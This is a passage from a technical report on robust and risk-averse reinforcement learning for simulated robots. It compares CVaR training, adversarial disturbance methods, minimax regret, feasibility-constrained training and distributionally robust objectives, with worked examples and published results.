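A designer who guesses P badly may train for the wrong models. EPOpt therefore has an optional second stage, which corrects P with data from the target machine. Each round trains a policy on the current P, runs it once on the target, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new P(ξ) ∝ P(ξ) · Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, ξ).

The product is the probability that model ξ would have produced the movements seen on the target. If a model with a light torso would have risen faster than the target did after the same push, models with light torsos become less probable. The algorithm samples many values of ξ, weights them by this formula and fits a new normal distribution to them. As P narrows, the worst tenth of its models become more like the target, and the policy has to handle less variation between models.

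In the test, the target was a hopper whose mass and friction were very far from the values likely under P. The policy's return exceeded 2,500 after five runs on the target, and the policy performed well after 11. Rajeswaran and colleagues estimate that TRPO would need more than 20,000 runs to reach the same level if trained only on the target. This comparison excludes the simulated runs that EPOpt needs between rounds, though those take few resources.

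But the target was another version of the same simulator, so some ξ reproduced it exactly. No rigid model would exactly match a real robot with a bending leg. The update would still favour the best-fitting one, and P could concentrate around a wrong value. The test also had only two unknown parameters. Rajeswaran and colleagues acknowledge that sampling requires a lot of computation as the number grows, and that the update is less reliable if the prior gives the true model very little probability.

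### Bad models or bad luck?

Rajeswaran and colleagues define an objective that ranks models by their expected return, J(π, ξ). Their algorithm, however, runs each model only once and ranks the runs, so a run can fall in the worst fraction because its model is difficult or just by chance.

Suppose a tenth of the models have a heavy torso and always return 2,000. The rest have a light torso and return 3,222, except in one run in ten, when the hopper stumbles and returns 1,000. Light models then average 3,000, so the worst tenth of models are exactly the heavy ones. But a typical batch of 240 runs contains about 22 stumbles on light models, which make up nearly all of the 24 worst runs. A policy trained on those 24 runs would train mostly on stumbles and very little on heavy torsos. The average return is 2,000 over the worst tenth of models and 1,100 over the worst tenth of runs.

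One remedy is to run each model several times and rank the models by their averages. With ten runs per model, a light model would rank below a heavy one only if the hopper stumbled in at least six of them, which has a probability of about 0.015%. But the batch would then need 2,400 runs.

How much this matters depends on the task. For the hopper policy trained with ε = 0.1, the 10th percentile of returns on a given model was close to the average on that model, so luck in the starting position had little effect by the end of training. It may have mattered more earlier, when the policy was less reliable and was still randomly varying its actions.

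Minimising the harm from bad runs is also a reasonable aim, for example if any fall destroys the robot. But it differs from doing well on difficult models, and it can reward different behaviour late in a run. A hopper that has already earned more than q can take risks without affecting the tail, so the best policy may depend on the reward so far. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that the best policy for this objective generally depends on the history, although many researchers have obtained useful results with policies that see only the current state.

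*Train Hard, Fight Easy* shows that ranking models also solves the baseline problem. The paper is about meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy with memory to adapt to whichever task it meets, and a task can be one setting of the simulator parameters. When the tail is made up of tasks, the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient averaged over the worst tasks, and any constant baseline gives the right expected value. This works because the policy has no effect on how often the simulator draws a heavy torso, though it can affect how often stumbles happen. The set of worst tasks can still change as the policy improves, but this adds nothing to the gradient, because tasks enter and leave the set only when their expected return is q.

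The paper turns this result into an algorithm called CVaR-ML, which runs each task M times, averages each task's returns and trains on the worst tasks. In the experiments M was 1, so luck still affected the ranking. CVaR-ML did well on a small navigation problem but failed completely on every version of the half-cheetah. When the mass varied, its average return over the worst 5% of tasks was 38, compared with 1,072 for the method it was built on. More training didn't help. Greenberg and colleagues suspect that selecting only the worst tasks left too few runs in each update.

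### When every bad run looks the same

With ε = 0.1, EPOpt discards nine tenths of its simulated runs. For the exact CVaR gradient, this makes the variance of the estimate about ten times as large, as would using a batch a tenth of the size. Very small values of ε make the problem worse. In an experiment on Tetris, Tamar and colleagues used 200 runs per update and ε = 0.01, so the tail contained two runs. The better run's return was q, so its R − q was zero and the whole update would depend on the other run. Importance sampling made learning more than twice as fast.

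Discarding the best runs can also hide the solution. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. A policy can reach the target by a short path or a long one, and it loses a point per step, up to 32 points. In 20% of runs, a guard on the short path charges a random fee averaging 32 points. The expected fee is 6.4 points, so the short path has the better average, but the long path is better for the worst 5% of runs because it avoids the guard.

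Standard CVaR training, with 400 runs per update and ε = 0.05, never learned the long path. At one stage up to half of the runs took it, but none of those was among the worst 20, so the algorithm never trained on a success. Soon nearly all of the worst runs avoided the guard, never reached the target and returned exactly −32. The cut-off q was then also −32, every R − q was zero, and learning stopped.

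Greenberg and colleagues prove that such a trap is very hard to leave. If the worst fraction β of runs all have the same return, and β is larger than ε, the probability of escaping within n updates of N runs each is at most

n · exp( −2N(β − ε)² ).

For N = 400, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. In the maze, β reached 0.9. The proof requires exact ties in return, which are unlikely in the hopper because its return includes its speed. A hopper whose worst runs are all early falls could still learn slowly for a similar reason, since small differences between falls give little information about how to stay up.

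The CeSoR method has two parts. The level ε starts at 1 and falls steadily to its final value over the first 80% of training, so the policy sees successful runs early. Meanwhile, a sampler makes difficult conditions more common, in this case by raising the probability of a guard and the size of the fee, so a successful run has to succeed under those conditions.

Neither the sampler nor the gradual change in ε was enough alone. Training with only the sampler was as blind as before. When only ε changed, the policy learned the short path while ε was high. By the time ε was low enough to penalise the guard's fee, the policy no longer tried the long path, so it had no examples of that path to learn from. Starting from an ordinary average-case policy failed for the same reason.

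That last result matters for EPOpt because its first 100 updates are ordinary average-case training. The hopper may have avoided this problem because a robust gait is a modified version of a fast one, while the two routes through the maze have little in common. EPOpt's schedule could fail on a machine whose safe way of moving is entirely different from its fast one.

CeSoR also did better in a driving simulation, where the car had to follow an erratic leader that occasionally braked hard. With ε = 0.01, it reduced the average cost of the worst runs by 28% compared with both standard CVaR training and average-case training. Its policy kept a longer distance from the leader and avoided the rare collisions of the average-case policy. Standard CVaR training did worse than average-case training even on the CVaR it was meant to improve. In a third task, managing computer servers, the standard CVaR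 policy kept eight servers running constantly, while CeSoR's policy kept five and added more when demand rose. Some of the conservatism of CVaR policies may therefore come from poor training rather than from the objective.

Researchers are still working on these difficulties. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* identifies the discarded runs and the vanishing gradient as the main weaknesses of the standard method, and proposes using the gradient of the cut-off to address them.

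### Drawing difficult models more often

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* uses a similar sampler to avoid discarding anything. Its second algorithm, RoML, draws models from an adjustable distribution Q and trains on every run. It then moves Q towards the models with the lowest returns:

- take roughly the worst 20% of runs in the batch,
- give each one a weight of P(ξ)/Q(ξ), and
- choose the new Q that best fits the weighted models.

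Repeating this moves Q towards the difficult models in stages, so ε can be much smaller than 20%. The weights and a lower limit on the cut-off keep Q from going beyond the worst fraction ε under P. RoML maximises the average return under Q, which approximates the CVaR if Q matches that fraction. Because Q summarises many runs, a single unlucky run on an easy model should have less influence than in EPOpt.

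The table shows the mean return over the worst 5% of 1,000 test models, averaged over 30 training runs. Greenberg and colleagues added CVaR-ML and RoML to VariBAD, an existing method for training policies with memory, without changing VariBAD's settings.

| Robot and what varies | VariBAD | With CVaR-ML | With RoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mass | 1,072 | 38 | 1,259 |
| Half-cheetah, mass, head size and damping | 835 | 76 | 935 |
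| Half-cheetah, ten quantities (set a) | 1,126 | 120 | 1,227 |
| Half-cheetah, ten quantities (set b) | 1,536 | 141 | 1,697 |
| Half-cheetah, ten quantities (set c) | 988 | 81 | 999 |
| Humanoid, mass | 1,283 | not reported | 1,378 |
| Ant, mass | 1,370 | not reported | 1,385 |

RoML raised this figure in all 18 comparisons, which included a second base method and tasks with varying goals. The gains were modest, ranging from about 1% on the ant to 17% on the half-cheetah with varying mass, and a few were smaller than the standard deviation between training runs. In 5 of the 18 cases the ordinary average also rose slightly, so training on difficult models does not always lower performance on easy ones. With varying mass, the humanoid learned to lean forward when its body was heavy and let gravity help.

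The sampler's success depends on the shapes that Q can take. If Q has a single peak, it can concentrate on heavy hoppers on slippery ground or on light hoppers on rough ground, but not on both. A policy that fails in both cases would then get extra training in only one of them.

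## How is a worst case found for a neural-network policy in a nonlinear simulator?

In the linear example with a between 0.9 and 1.2, a = 1.2 was the worst model for every sensible gain. For a hopper, the worst model can't be identified in advance like this. The same policy might jump too high with a light torso and not high enough with a heavy one, so its return could have a low point at each end of the mass range. A search that starts in the middle and moves toward lower return finds only one of them. If the policy then learns to cope with heavy torsos, the worst case shifts to light ones.

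Testing every model is too slow to repeat during training. For tasks with three uncertain parameters, *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) evaluates each trained policy by running it 30 times on each of 1,000 models in a grid. With runs of 1,000 steps, this takes 30 million steps per policy, six times as many as were used to train it. Faster methods have to estimate where the worst case is, and they differ mainly in how they do so.

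### An adversary that pushes the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced a method known as RARL, leaves the parameters alone and trains a second network, the adversary, to push the robot. On the hopper the adversary applies a force to the foot, and on the half-cheetah it pushes the torso and both feet. Its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. This is the game behind H∞ control, with a fixed limit on the force instead of a penalty on its energy. Training alternates between the two networks:

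- hold the adversary fixed and update the policy several times to raise the return,
- hold the policy fixed and update the adversary several times to lower the return, and
- repeat.

The adversary can learn subtle attacks. When a cart is moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart has to go even faster to stay under it. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

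The force limit plays a similar role to ε in CVaR training. With a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary training, and a higher limit puts more weight on bad outcomes. If the limit is too high, learning becomes unstable, and at still higher limits no policy can do the task.

### Does robustness to forces carry over to mass and friction?

RARL rests on the hypothesis that a wrong model acts like an extra force. For mass this follows from Newton's second law. A torso with extra mass Δm moves exactly as the original torso would under an additional force of

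Δm × (gravity − acceleration).

However, the forces applied by RARL's adversary only loosely match the effects of a wrong mass. The force from a heavier torso acts on the torso, while the hopper's adversary pushes the foot. The adversary can also reverse its push at any moment, which a constant mass cannot reproduce. Training may therefore leave out some effects of a wrong mass and include forces that no mass could produce.

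The original 2017 experiments compared RARL with ordinary TRPO training, using 50 policies per task. Even without any disturbance, RARL's best policy scored 7% higher on the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093), 8% higher on a two-legged walker, and about the same on the hopper. RARL's policies also kept more of their reward when the test mass or friction changed. But the ordinary policies had trained on a single model, so the experiments could not show whether pushing the robot works better than varying its mass.

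Lee and Lee (2026) made that comparison in *Taming the Adversary* on two simulated machines, with 20 training runs per method. They trained some policies with forces and others with random masses, then tested them on changed masses with no force applied. On a single pendulum on a cart, ordinary training had a cost of 19.4 for the worst combination of masses. RARL did slightly worse at 21.9, and training with random forces did much worse at 39.2. Domain randomization, whose ranges covered the test masses, had a cost of 11.8.

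The result was different on a double pendulum, where one pole balances on top of another. Policies trained with random forces had a lower cost than those trained with domain randomization on eight of nine combinations of masses. Robustness to forces can therefore carry over to changes in mass, but it did so on only one of two rather similar machines. So a designer who knows the mass is uncertain has good reason to vary it directly.

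### Descending on the parameters

Tanabe and colleagues' method, M2TD3, searches over the simulator parameters for the worst case. It builds on TD3, an algorithm in which a network called the critic estimates the return that follows an action. In M2TD3 the critic also receives the simulator parameters, so it estimates Q(s, a, ξ), the return after taking action a in state s under simulator parameters ξ. M2TD3 can differentiate this estimate with respect to mass or friction even if the simulator has no usable derivatives.

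The algorithm draws a model for each training run and stores the resulting steps, which it uses to train the critic Q. At regular intervals, it averages Q(s, π(s), ξ̂) over stored states, where ξ̂ is its current guess at the worst model. It then slightly adjusts the policy π to raise this average and ξ̂ to lower it.

M2TD3 normally keeps five guesses at the worst case, because a single guess can get stuck at a local minimum. Each update moves only the guess with the lowest estimated return and trains the policy against it. The algorithm replaces a guess with a random one if it comes too close to another or is seldom the worst. On a pendulum with an uncertain pole mass, the average worst-case return was 577 with one guess, 822 with five and 907 with ten. With five guesses, it was only 541 when the algorithm did not replace those that were seldom the worst. The standard errors were around 100,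 so the difference between five and ten guesses may be due to chance.

M2TD3 is not guaranteed to find the worst model. The critic may be inaccurate for models that have rarely appeared in training, so training initially draws models from the whole range and only later concentrates on those near the current guesses of the worst one. The critic's estimates are also averaged over states from many different models, even though a heavy hopper and a light one visit different states. On two tasks with narrow parameter ranges, plain domain randomization had better final worst-case performance than M2TD3, and Tanabe and colleagues conclude that their optimisation can be improved.

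### A growing list of worst cases

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, avoid training against a moving target. Their method, IWOCS (incremental worst-case search), keeps a list of models and treats each one as an ordinary training problem:

- train a policy and a critic on the newest model in the list,
- for every state and action, take the lowest return that any critic in the list predicts,
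- form a combined policy that chooses the action for which this lowest prediction is highest,
- search the whole family for the model on which the combined policy does worst, and
- stop if its return there matches the prediction, or else add that model to the list and repeat.

The search runs the policy on many candidate models and gradually concentrates on those where it performs badly, so it needs no derivatives and can escape some local minima. With large neural networks, the critics are unreliable in states missing from their training data. IWOCS therefore ignores a critic if the current movement appears to differ from those in its training data, and uses a policy trained with domain randomization when no critic remains.

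The predictions can only fall as the list grows, so they must converge, but not necessarily to the best worst-case return. On a small grid world with 25 possible wind strengths, IWOCS found the worst one after two iterations and reached the exact answer. On a simulated humanoid that had to stand up, the worst-case return started at 56,700 in all ten runs and rose to between 68,800 and 74,600 in six. The other four stopped at 56,700 because the search found a model already in the list. The published results for those four policies also include returns of 138,000 or more on that same model, so the early stop may reflect an evaluation error.

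IWOCS can also stop at a suboptimal policy even when every calculation is exact. Suppose a motor may be wired forwards or backwards, and the controller must choose between two commands without knowing which. The right command earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Each command earns 0 under one of the wirings, so the lowest predicted return is 0 for both. IWOCS picks either command, finds a worst case of 0 as predicted, and stops. A policy that chooses each command with probability ½ would have an expected return of ½ under both wirings.

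The theory behind IWOCS excludes this case by assuming that the adversary can choose the model separately for each state and action. The adversary could then make both commands fail, so 0 would be the right answer. A motor with fixed wiring does not meet this condition. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that the robot simulations in their tests do not meet it either.

### Why the game may never settle

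The motor example also shows how alternating training can cycle. If the policy favours one command, the adversary switches the wiring, the policy changes its command, and the adversary switches the wiring back. Each side keeps making its best response to the other, but the policy never learns to choose between the two commands at random with equal probability.

Tanabe and colleagues give an example in which alternation diverges although the game has an obvious solution. The policy chooses a number x to maximise

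y² − x² + αxy,

and the adversary chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. The policy's best reply is x = αy/2 and the adversary's is y = −αx/2, so for any α above 2 the replies grow. With α = 3 and a starting value of y = 1, the policy answers 1.5, the adversary −2.25, the policy −3.375 and the adversary 5.06.

Small simultaneous steps avoid this overshoot. If each side moves by 0.1 times its own gradient, the distance from the solution shrinks by about 15% per step. M2TD3 uses this kind of update, but it doesn't work for every game. Without the x² and y² terms, the same steps would spiral slowly outwards.

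A different failure occurs when the adversary learns faster than the policy. Lee and Lee describe adversaries that apply very large disturbances before the policy can handle small ones. The policy then has few successes to learn from, as in EPOpt's early updates.

### Many adversaries instead of one

A policy trained against a single adversary may learn to resist only the kind of disturbance that adversary produces. Vinitsky and colleagues' 2020 method, Robustness via Adversary Populations, trains the policy against several adversaries. Zouitine and colleagues explain that this exposes the policy to more varied disturbances and helps prevent training from converging to points that are not solutions of the game.

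*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) grows populations of both policies and adversaries, using a general method for games called policy space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO measures the return of each policy against each adversary and solves the resulting table as a small game, which gives a probability for each policy and each adversary. It then trains a new policy against that mixture of adversaries, adds new adversaries, and solves the larger table.

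For the motor, once the table contains both commands and both wirings, the solution gives each a probability of ½ and the cycle ends. Each policy added to the population requires a new round of training. Because the result is a mixture of policies, the controller has to draw one at random at the start of each run.

### Making large disturbances less attractive

Lee and Lee change the adversary's objective so that it gains less from simply pushing harder. Their method, CoDRA (cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training), uses the ratio C/D, where C is the accumulated cost and D is the accumulated squared size of the disturbance. The adversary follows the gradient of log C − log D,

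∇C/C − ∇D/D,

so a larger disturbance benefits it only if C grows by a greater percentage than D. In a linear system that starts at rest, doubling the disturbance quadruples both, and the adversary gains nothing. The policy still tries to lower the ordinary cost.

This ratio resembles the one in H∞ control, but it gives no H∞ guarantee because it describes only the current policy and adversary. The pendulum starts slightly off balance, so it has some cost even when nothing pushes it. C/D therefore becomes infinite as the disturbance shrinks to zero, and an adversary could score best by applying almost no disturbance. The algorithm adds 1 to both denominators in the gradient, mainly for numerical stability, and this also removes the infinite reward.

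Lee and Lee tested the finished double-pendulum policies against a constant sideways force. During training, the adversary could use forces of up to 5.

| Test force | Cost with CoDRA | Lowest cost among the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of runs with CoDRA and in at least 54% with each of RARL, ordinary training and domain randomization. At a force of 6, it fell in 78% of runs even with CoDRA. CoDRA also had the lowest cost on eight of the nine combinations of masses. The exception was a light lower pole with a heavy upper one, where its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the best method.

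CoDRA did not help on the single pendulum. Its cost without a disturbance was 1.91, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training and 0.59 for RARL, and RARL also did better than CoDRA under the largest force. Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained adversary would do the most damage. A fall ends the run on the double pendulum, while on the single pendulum the policy can usually recover. Tests on two small machines are not enough to confirm their suggestion.

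### Reweighting the simulator's own outcomes

In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) argue that a limited set of candidate worst cases can miss the worst distribution, which may lie between the candidates. Their method, RAPO, gives bad outcomes more weight than an ordinary average would, without using an adversary that applies forces.

For a given state and action, RAPO samples several possible next states from simulated models with different parameters, and the critic estimates the value V of each. Instead of averaging these values, RAPO uses

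−(1/η) · log E[ exp(−ηV) ] − ε/η,

with η chosen to make the expression as large as possible. The result equals the lowest average that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of the samples within a budget ε. (The budget limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, so ε here is not the CVaR level.) The exponential is closely related to the risk-sensitive cost in classical control.

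Suppose nine of ten equally likely next states have a value of 3,000 and the tenth has a value of 1,000. The ordinary average is 2,800. With a budget of 0.1, an adversary can raise the probability of the bad state from 10% to about 26%, which lowers the average to about 2,490. The adversary would need a budget of log 10, or about 2.3, to lower the average to the minimum of 1,000.

Solving for η at every step would be slow, so a small network learns to predict it from the state, and a numerical correction keeps the result within the budget. Kim and Sreenath show that a small error in η matters little, because its effect on the training target is proportional to the square of the error. RAPO also samples models with low predicted returns more often, using a second budget to keep the sampling weights close to the original ones. Kim and Sreenath report that RAPO outperformed other robust methods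 and performed better under dynamics outside the training range.

RAPO's reweighting starts afresh at every step, so it guards against parameters that change within a run. This is useful for drift but overcautious for a torso whose mass is constant. Tanabe and colleagues saw the effect of such caution in M3DDPG, an older method that assumes the worst parameters at every step. In their tests, it usually did worse than a version of M2TD3 built on the same base algorithm.

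### Models on which no policy can succeed

A more effective search for the worst case can make the policy worse if the range includes impossible conditions. Lanier and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets, one of which is locked, and is penalized for a failed attempt. The adversary always hides the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to try, even though it should always try if the real bowl is always in an unlocked cabinet.

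The test used a small platform surrounded by lava. The policy loses 1 point per step until it reaches a hidden goal, for up to 20 steps. If it steps into the lava, it loses 15 points and the run ends. The adversary learned to put the goal in the lava. A policy that searched the platform for all 20 steps would then lose 20 points, so the minimax policy jumped straight into the lava. Domain randomization led to the same behaviour, because most of the possible goal positions were in the lava.

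A designer can sometimes remove impossible models by hand, for example by lowering the limit on a force. This is harder when the simulator has many parameters whose values are impossible only in certain combinations.

### Minimax regret

One reply is minimax regret. If J*(ξ) is the best achievable return on model ξ, the objective is to minimise the largest regret:

minimise over π: max [ J*(ξ) − J(π, ξ) ], with the maximum over all ξ in U.

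If every policy fails equally badly on a model, regret on that model is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing it. PAIRED (Dennis et al., 2020) uses this objective. Since J* is unknown, PAIRED trains a second learner on the same models and estimates regret as the difference between the two learners' returns.

The linear example shows what is lost by minimizing regret. The table uses the same range of a and the same costs as before, and regret is the cost above the lowest achievable for each a.

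| Design | Gain g | Average cost | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | 0.252 | 224 | 635 | 192 |
| Minimax regret | 0.264 | 225 | 571 | 127 |
| CVaR, ε = 0.2 | 0.324 | 248 | 456 | 168 |
| Minimax | 0.369 | 274 | 443 | 201 |

The minimax-regret design is close to the average-case one, and its worst cost is 29% above the minimax design's. Its largest regret, 127, occurs both at a = 1.2 and near a = 0.98, where the lowest achievable costs are 443 and about 18. The regret is the same at both points, but if the machine breaks at a cost of 500, the designer would much rather have the extra cost near a = 0.98.

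Regret does not always exclude impossible models either. If the goal is in the lava, the best policy jumps in immediately and loses about 15 points, while a policy that searches the platform loses 20. The searching policy therefore has a regret of about 5, although neither policy can succeed. In Lanier and colleagues' experiment, the regret adversary still placed some goals in the lava, and the policy was not optimal for the worst reachable goal.

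### Training only on feasible models

Lanier and colleagues address this problem with feasible adversarial robust reinforcement learning (FARR). The designer sets a threshold λ, and a model counts as feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least λ on it. The adversary receives a large penalty for choosing an infeasible model and otherwise plays the ordinary minimax game. In the cabinet example, the adversary then hides the bowl in the harder of the two unlocked cabinets, and the robot learns to fetch it.

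FARR judges feasibility by training a separate policy on each candidate model. It picks the candidates at random, three per round in the experiments, and uses PSRO to find the best mixture of them. This would take a lot of computation with many parameters, and Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that a better search is needed.

On the platform, FARR had the best return on the worst reachable goal. The methods were also tested on a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker, with an adversary that chose the distribution of random forces on the torso. Minimax training failed consistently, because the adversary chose forces that no policy could withstand. Domain randomization and regret-based training sometimes did well, depending on the threshold λ, but FARR was more reliable across the three values tried for each robot. Checking which force distributions were feasible involved training seven policies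 on each of 121 distributions for every robot, which would be impractical for a larger family.

FARR replaces the choice of a range with the choice of a feasibility threshold λ. This choice can matter just as much, because a threshold that excludes difficult but real models leaves the policy unprepared for them. In the linear example, suppose a model counts as feasible if some controller has a cost of at most 112 on it. Only values of a up to 1.05 then qualify, so FARR selects the design for a = 1.05, which is unstable for every a above 1.106.

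Neither regret nor FARR helps when each model is feasible but no single policy works for all of them. In the earlier example with a = 3, no gain k stabilises the machine for both b = 0.6 and b = 1.4. FARR keeps both models, and every fixed gain has infinite regret on at least one of them. The designer has to narrow the range of b or use a policy with memory.

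## What changes when the uncertainty is about the distribution itself?

Domain randomization relies on a single training distribution, while a worst-case method ignores probabilities altogether. Distributionally robust training lies between the two. The designer chooses a training distribution P and an ambiguity set, which is a set of distributions close to P, and maximises the lowest expected return over that set:

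maximise over π: min E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Q and the minimum over all Q in the ambiguity set.

If the set contains only P, training reduces to domain randomization. If it contains every distribution on the support of P, an adversary can put all the probability on the worst model, and the objective becomes minimax. Between these extremes, the result depends on the set's shape and size (its radius).

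### CVaR as a limit on reweighting

CVaR at level ε is the case in which the adversary can multiply each model's probability by at most 1/ε. To lower the average as far as possible, the adversary raises the worst model's probability to its limit, then the next worst, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. Only the models in the worst fraction ε under P then have any probability.

The earlier example of a robot crossing three surfaces confirms this. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of ice from 1% to 10% and of slippery ground from 9% to 90%, which reduces the probability of ordinary ground to zero. The Fast policy then averages 0.1 × (−500) + 0.9 × 60 = 4, the same as its CVaR.

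The minimum over Q has one unknown for every model, but a dual formula replaces it with a maximum over a single number. For any number c and any permitted Q,

E_Q[J] ≥ c − E_Q[ max(0, c − J) ] ≥ c − (1/ε) · E_P[ max(0, c − J) ],

where the second step uses the limit on Q. If c is the cut-off q, both steps are equalities for the adversary's best Q. The maximum of the right-hand side over c is therefore the CVaR, in the form that Rockafellar and Uryasev's method uses.

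EPOpt is thus an approximate form of distributionally robust training, in which ε also sets how far the real distribution of models is allowed to differ from P. If a designer believes that no model is more than ten times as common in reality as in P, setting ε = 0.1 gives a lower bound on the real average return.

### The Kullback–Leibler ball and exponential risk

Another common ambiguity set contains every Q whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P, E_Q[ log(Q/P) ], is at most ρ. Its dual has the same form as the formula that Kim and Sreenath's RAPO uses for next states, with η written for 1/η:

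max over η > 0 of { −η · log E_P[ exp(−J/η) ] − ηρ }.

To derive it, charge the adversary a price η for each unit of divergence above ρ and minimise E_Q[J] + η(KL − ρ) over all Q. The minimiser is

Q(ξ) ∝ P(ξ) · exp( −J(π, ξ)/η ),

and substituting it gives the expression in braces. The best η is the price at which the adversary uses exactly its budget, if the budget is too small to put all the probability on the worst model. Every model keeps some probability, whereas CVaR removes the better ones entirely.

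For a fixed η, the term ηρ is constant, and the rest is the exponential objective from risk-sensitive linear control with θ = 2/η, applied to variation between models instead of noise. Fixing η penalises divergence, while fixing ρ limits it. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses both kinds of objective, but measures the change in distribution by total variation.

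### What each distance allows

The total-variation distance between P and Q is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move 10% of the probability from the best models to the worst one. The table shows the lowest expected return of each policy on the three surfaces.

| Ambiguity set | Fast | Careful | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
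| P alone | 90.4 | 77.8 | 39.9 |
| KL, radius 0.1 | 48.1 | 68.6 | 39.2 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 30.4 | 64.8 | 38.9 |
| CVaR, ε = 0.1 | 4.0 | 58.0 | 39.0 |

All three ambiguity sets favour Careful, but they treat very rare conditions differently. If ice had a probability of 0.01%, the CVaR adversary could raise it to 0.1%, the KL adversary to about 2.3% and the total-variation adversary to about 10%. The total-variation adversary can also give probability to a model that P never produces, as long as the designer lists it as possible, but the CVaR and KL adversaries cannot do so at any level or radius.

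A Wasserstein distance depends on both how much probability moves and how far it moves. In the simplest version, the radius limits the average change in a parameter, so the adversary can make every torso slightly heavier or a few torsos much heavier. Wasserstein distances suit physical parameters because a mass of 9.1 is close to a mass of 9, even if the nominal distribution P includes no values above 9.

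The average-distance version fails on the linear example with a between 0.9 and 1.2. For any gain and any positive radius, the adversary can push a tiny share of models past the stability limit, which makes the expected cost infinite. A stricter version limits how far each model can move. With a limit of 0.02, the worst distribution is uniform from 0.92 to 1.22, and the best gain rises from 0.252 to 0.280. On the original range, the higher gain raises the average cost from 224 to 229 and lowers the cost at a = 1.2 from 635 to 517.

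### One name for two problems

So far, the ambiguity has been about parameters that the simulator draws once per run. Much of the theory with the same vocabulary is about the probabilities of the next state at every step. Because these probabilities form a distribution, some authors call a set of such distributions an ambiguity set, but in this report's terms it is an uncertainty set of models.

The same radius can let the adversary do much more harm when it applies to the next state than when it applies to the simulator parameters. With a total-variation radius of 0.01 on the parameters, the adversary can give the worst model an extra 1% of runs. With that radius on the next state, it can add a 1% chance of falling at every step, if a fall counts as a possible next state. A hopper would then have at most a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.004%, of completing 1,000 steps.

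Xu and Mannor (2010) studied a problem that seems to combine the two. The transition probabilities are random, and the designer knows only that their distribution lies in a set. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the environment redraws them independently at every step and the policy never sees the values drawn. The expected return then depends only on their mean, so the problem reduces to one with a set of possible mean transition probabilities. For example, if the ground is equally likely to give a slip probability of 0 or 0.2 at each step, the policy faces the same problem as with a constant slip probability of 0.1.

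If the ground instead stays the same for a whole run, the spread matters. Half of the runs have no slips, and the other half have one on about a fifth of the steps. A policy with memory can work out which kind of run it is in. Domain randomization poses this problem, which is much harder to solve exactly. Grand-Clément notes that maximising the average return is intractable in general, even for one known distribution over two models.

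### The robust Bellman equation

A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) is a sequential decision problem whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in a set. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) showed how to solve it if the adversary can choose separately at each state and action, an assumption known as rectangularity. The highest guaranteed return V(s) from each state s then satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

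V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min Σ p(s′)V(s′) },

where the sum runs over next states s′, and the minimum is over the distributions p permitted for that state and action. An algorithm can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 690 passes reduce it a thousandfold.

Duality again reduces the minimum over a whole distribution to a search over one number. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives this formula for total variation. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) adds versions for KL divergence and for chi-square divergence, which is based on squared changes in probability.

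### The price of rectangularity

A torso has the same mass in every state, but a rectangular set lets the adversary change it from one step to the next. A two-step problem shows the price:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + b, with x(0) = 0 and b = +1 or −1.

The cost is |x(1)| + |x(2)|. If b is unknown but fixed, the best first action is u(0) = 0, which gives |x(1)| = 1. Since x(1) = b, the policy can then use the observed state to choose u(1) = −2b, which makes x(2) = 0. The total cost is 1, and no policy can guarantee less.

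If the adversary can choose b again at the second step, the first observation is useless. The best action is u(1) = −x(1), the new b moves the state to +1 or −1, and the total cost is 2.

| Policy | b stays the same | b changes sign |
|---|---|---|
| Treats b as fixed | 1 | 3 |
| Guards against a new b at each step | 2 | 2 |

The rectangular policy still has a cost of 2 when b is constant, so assuming rectangularity worsens behaviour as well as the predicted cost. Over T steps with constant b, the policy that treats b as fixed has a cost of 1, while the rectangular policy has a cost of T. But if b can change sign, the rectangular policy has the lower worst-case cost, so rectangularity is a reasonable assumption for fast drift.

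Grand-Clément gives a similar example with discounted rewards. One of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the policy must be chosen without knowing which. With γ = 0.9, the best policy that ignores the past guarantees 2.37, one that uses its first result guarantees 4.29, and one chosen with the answer known from the start would earn 4.74.

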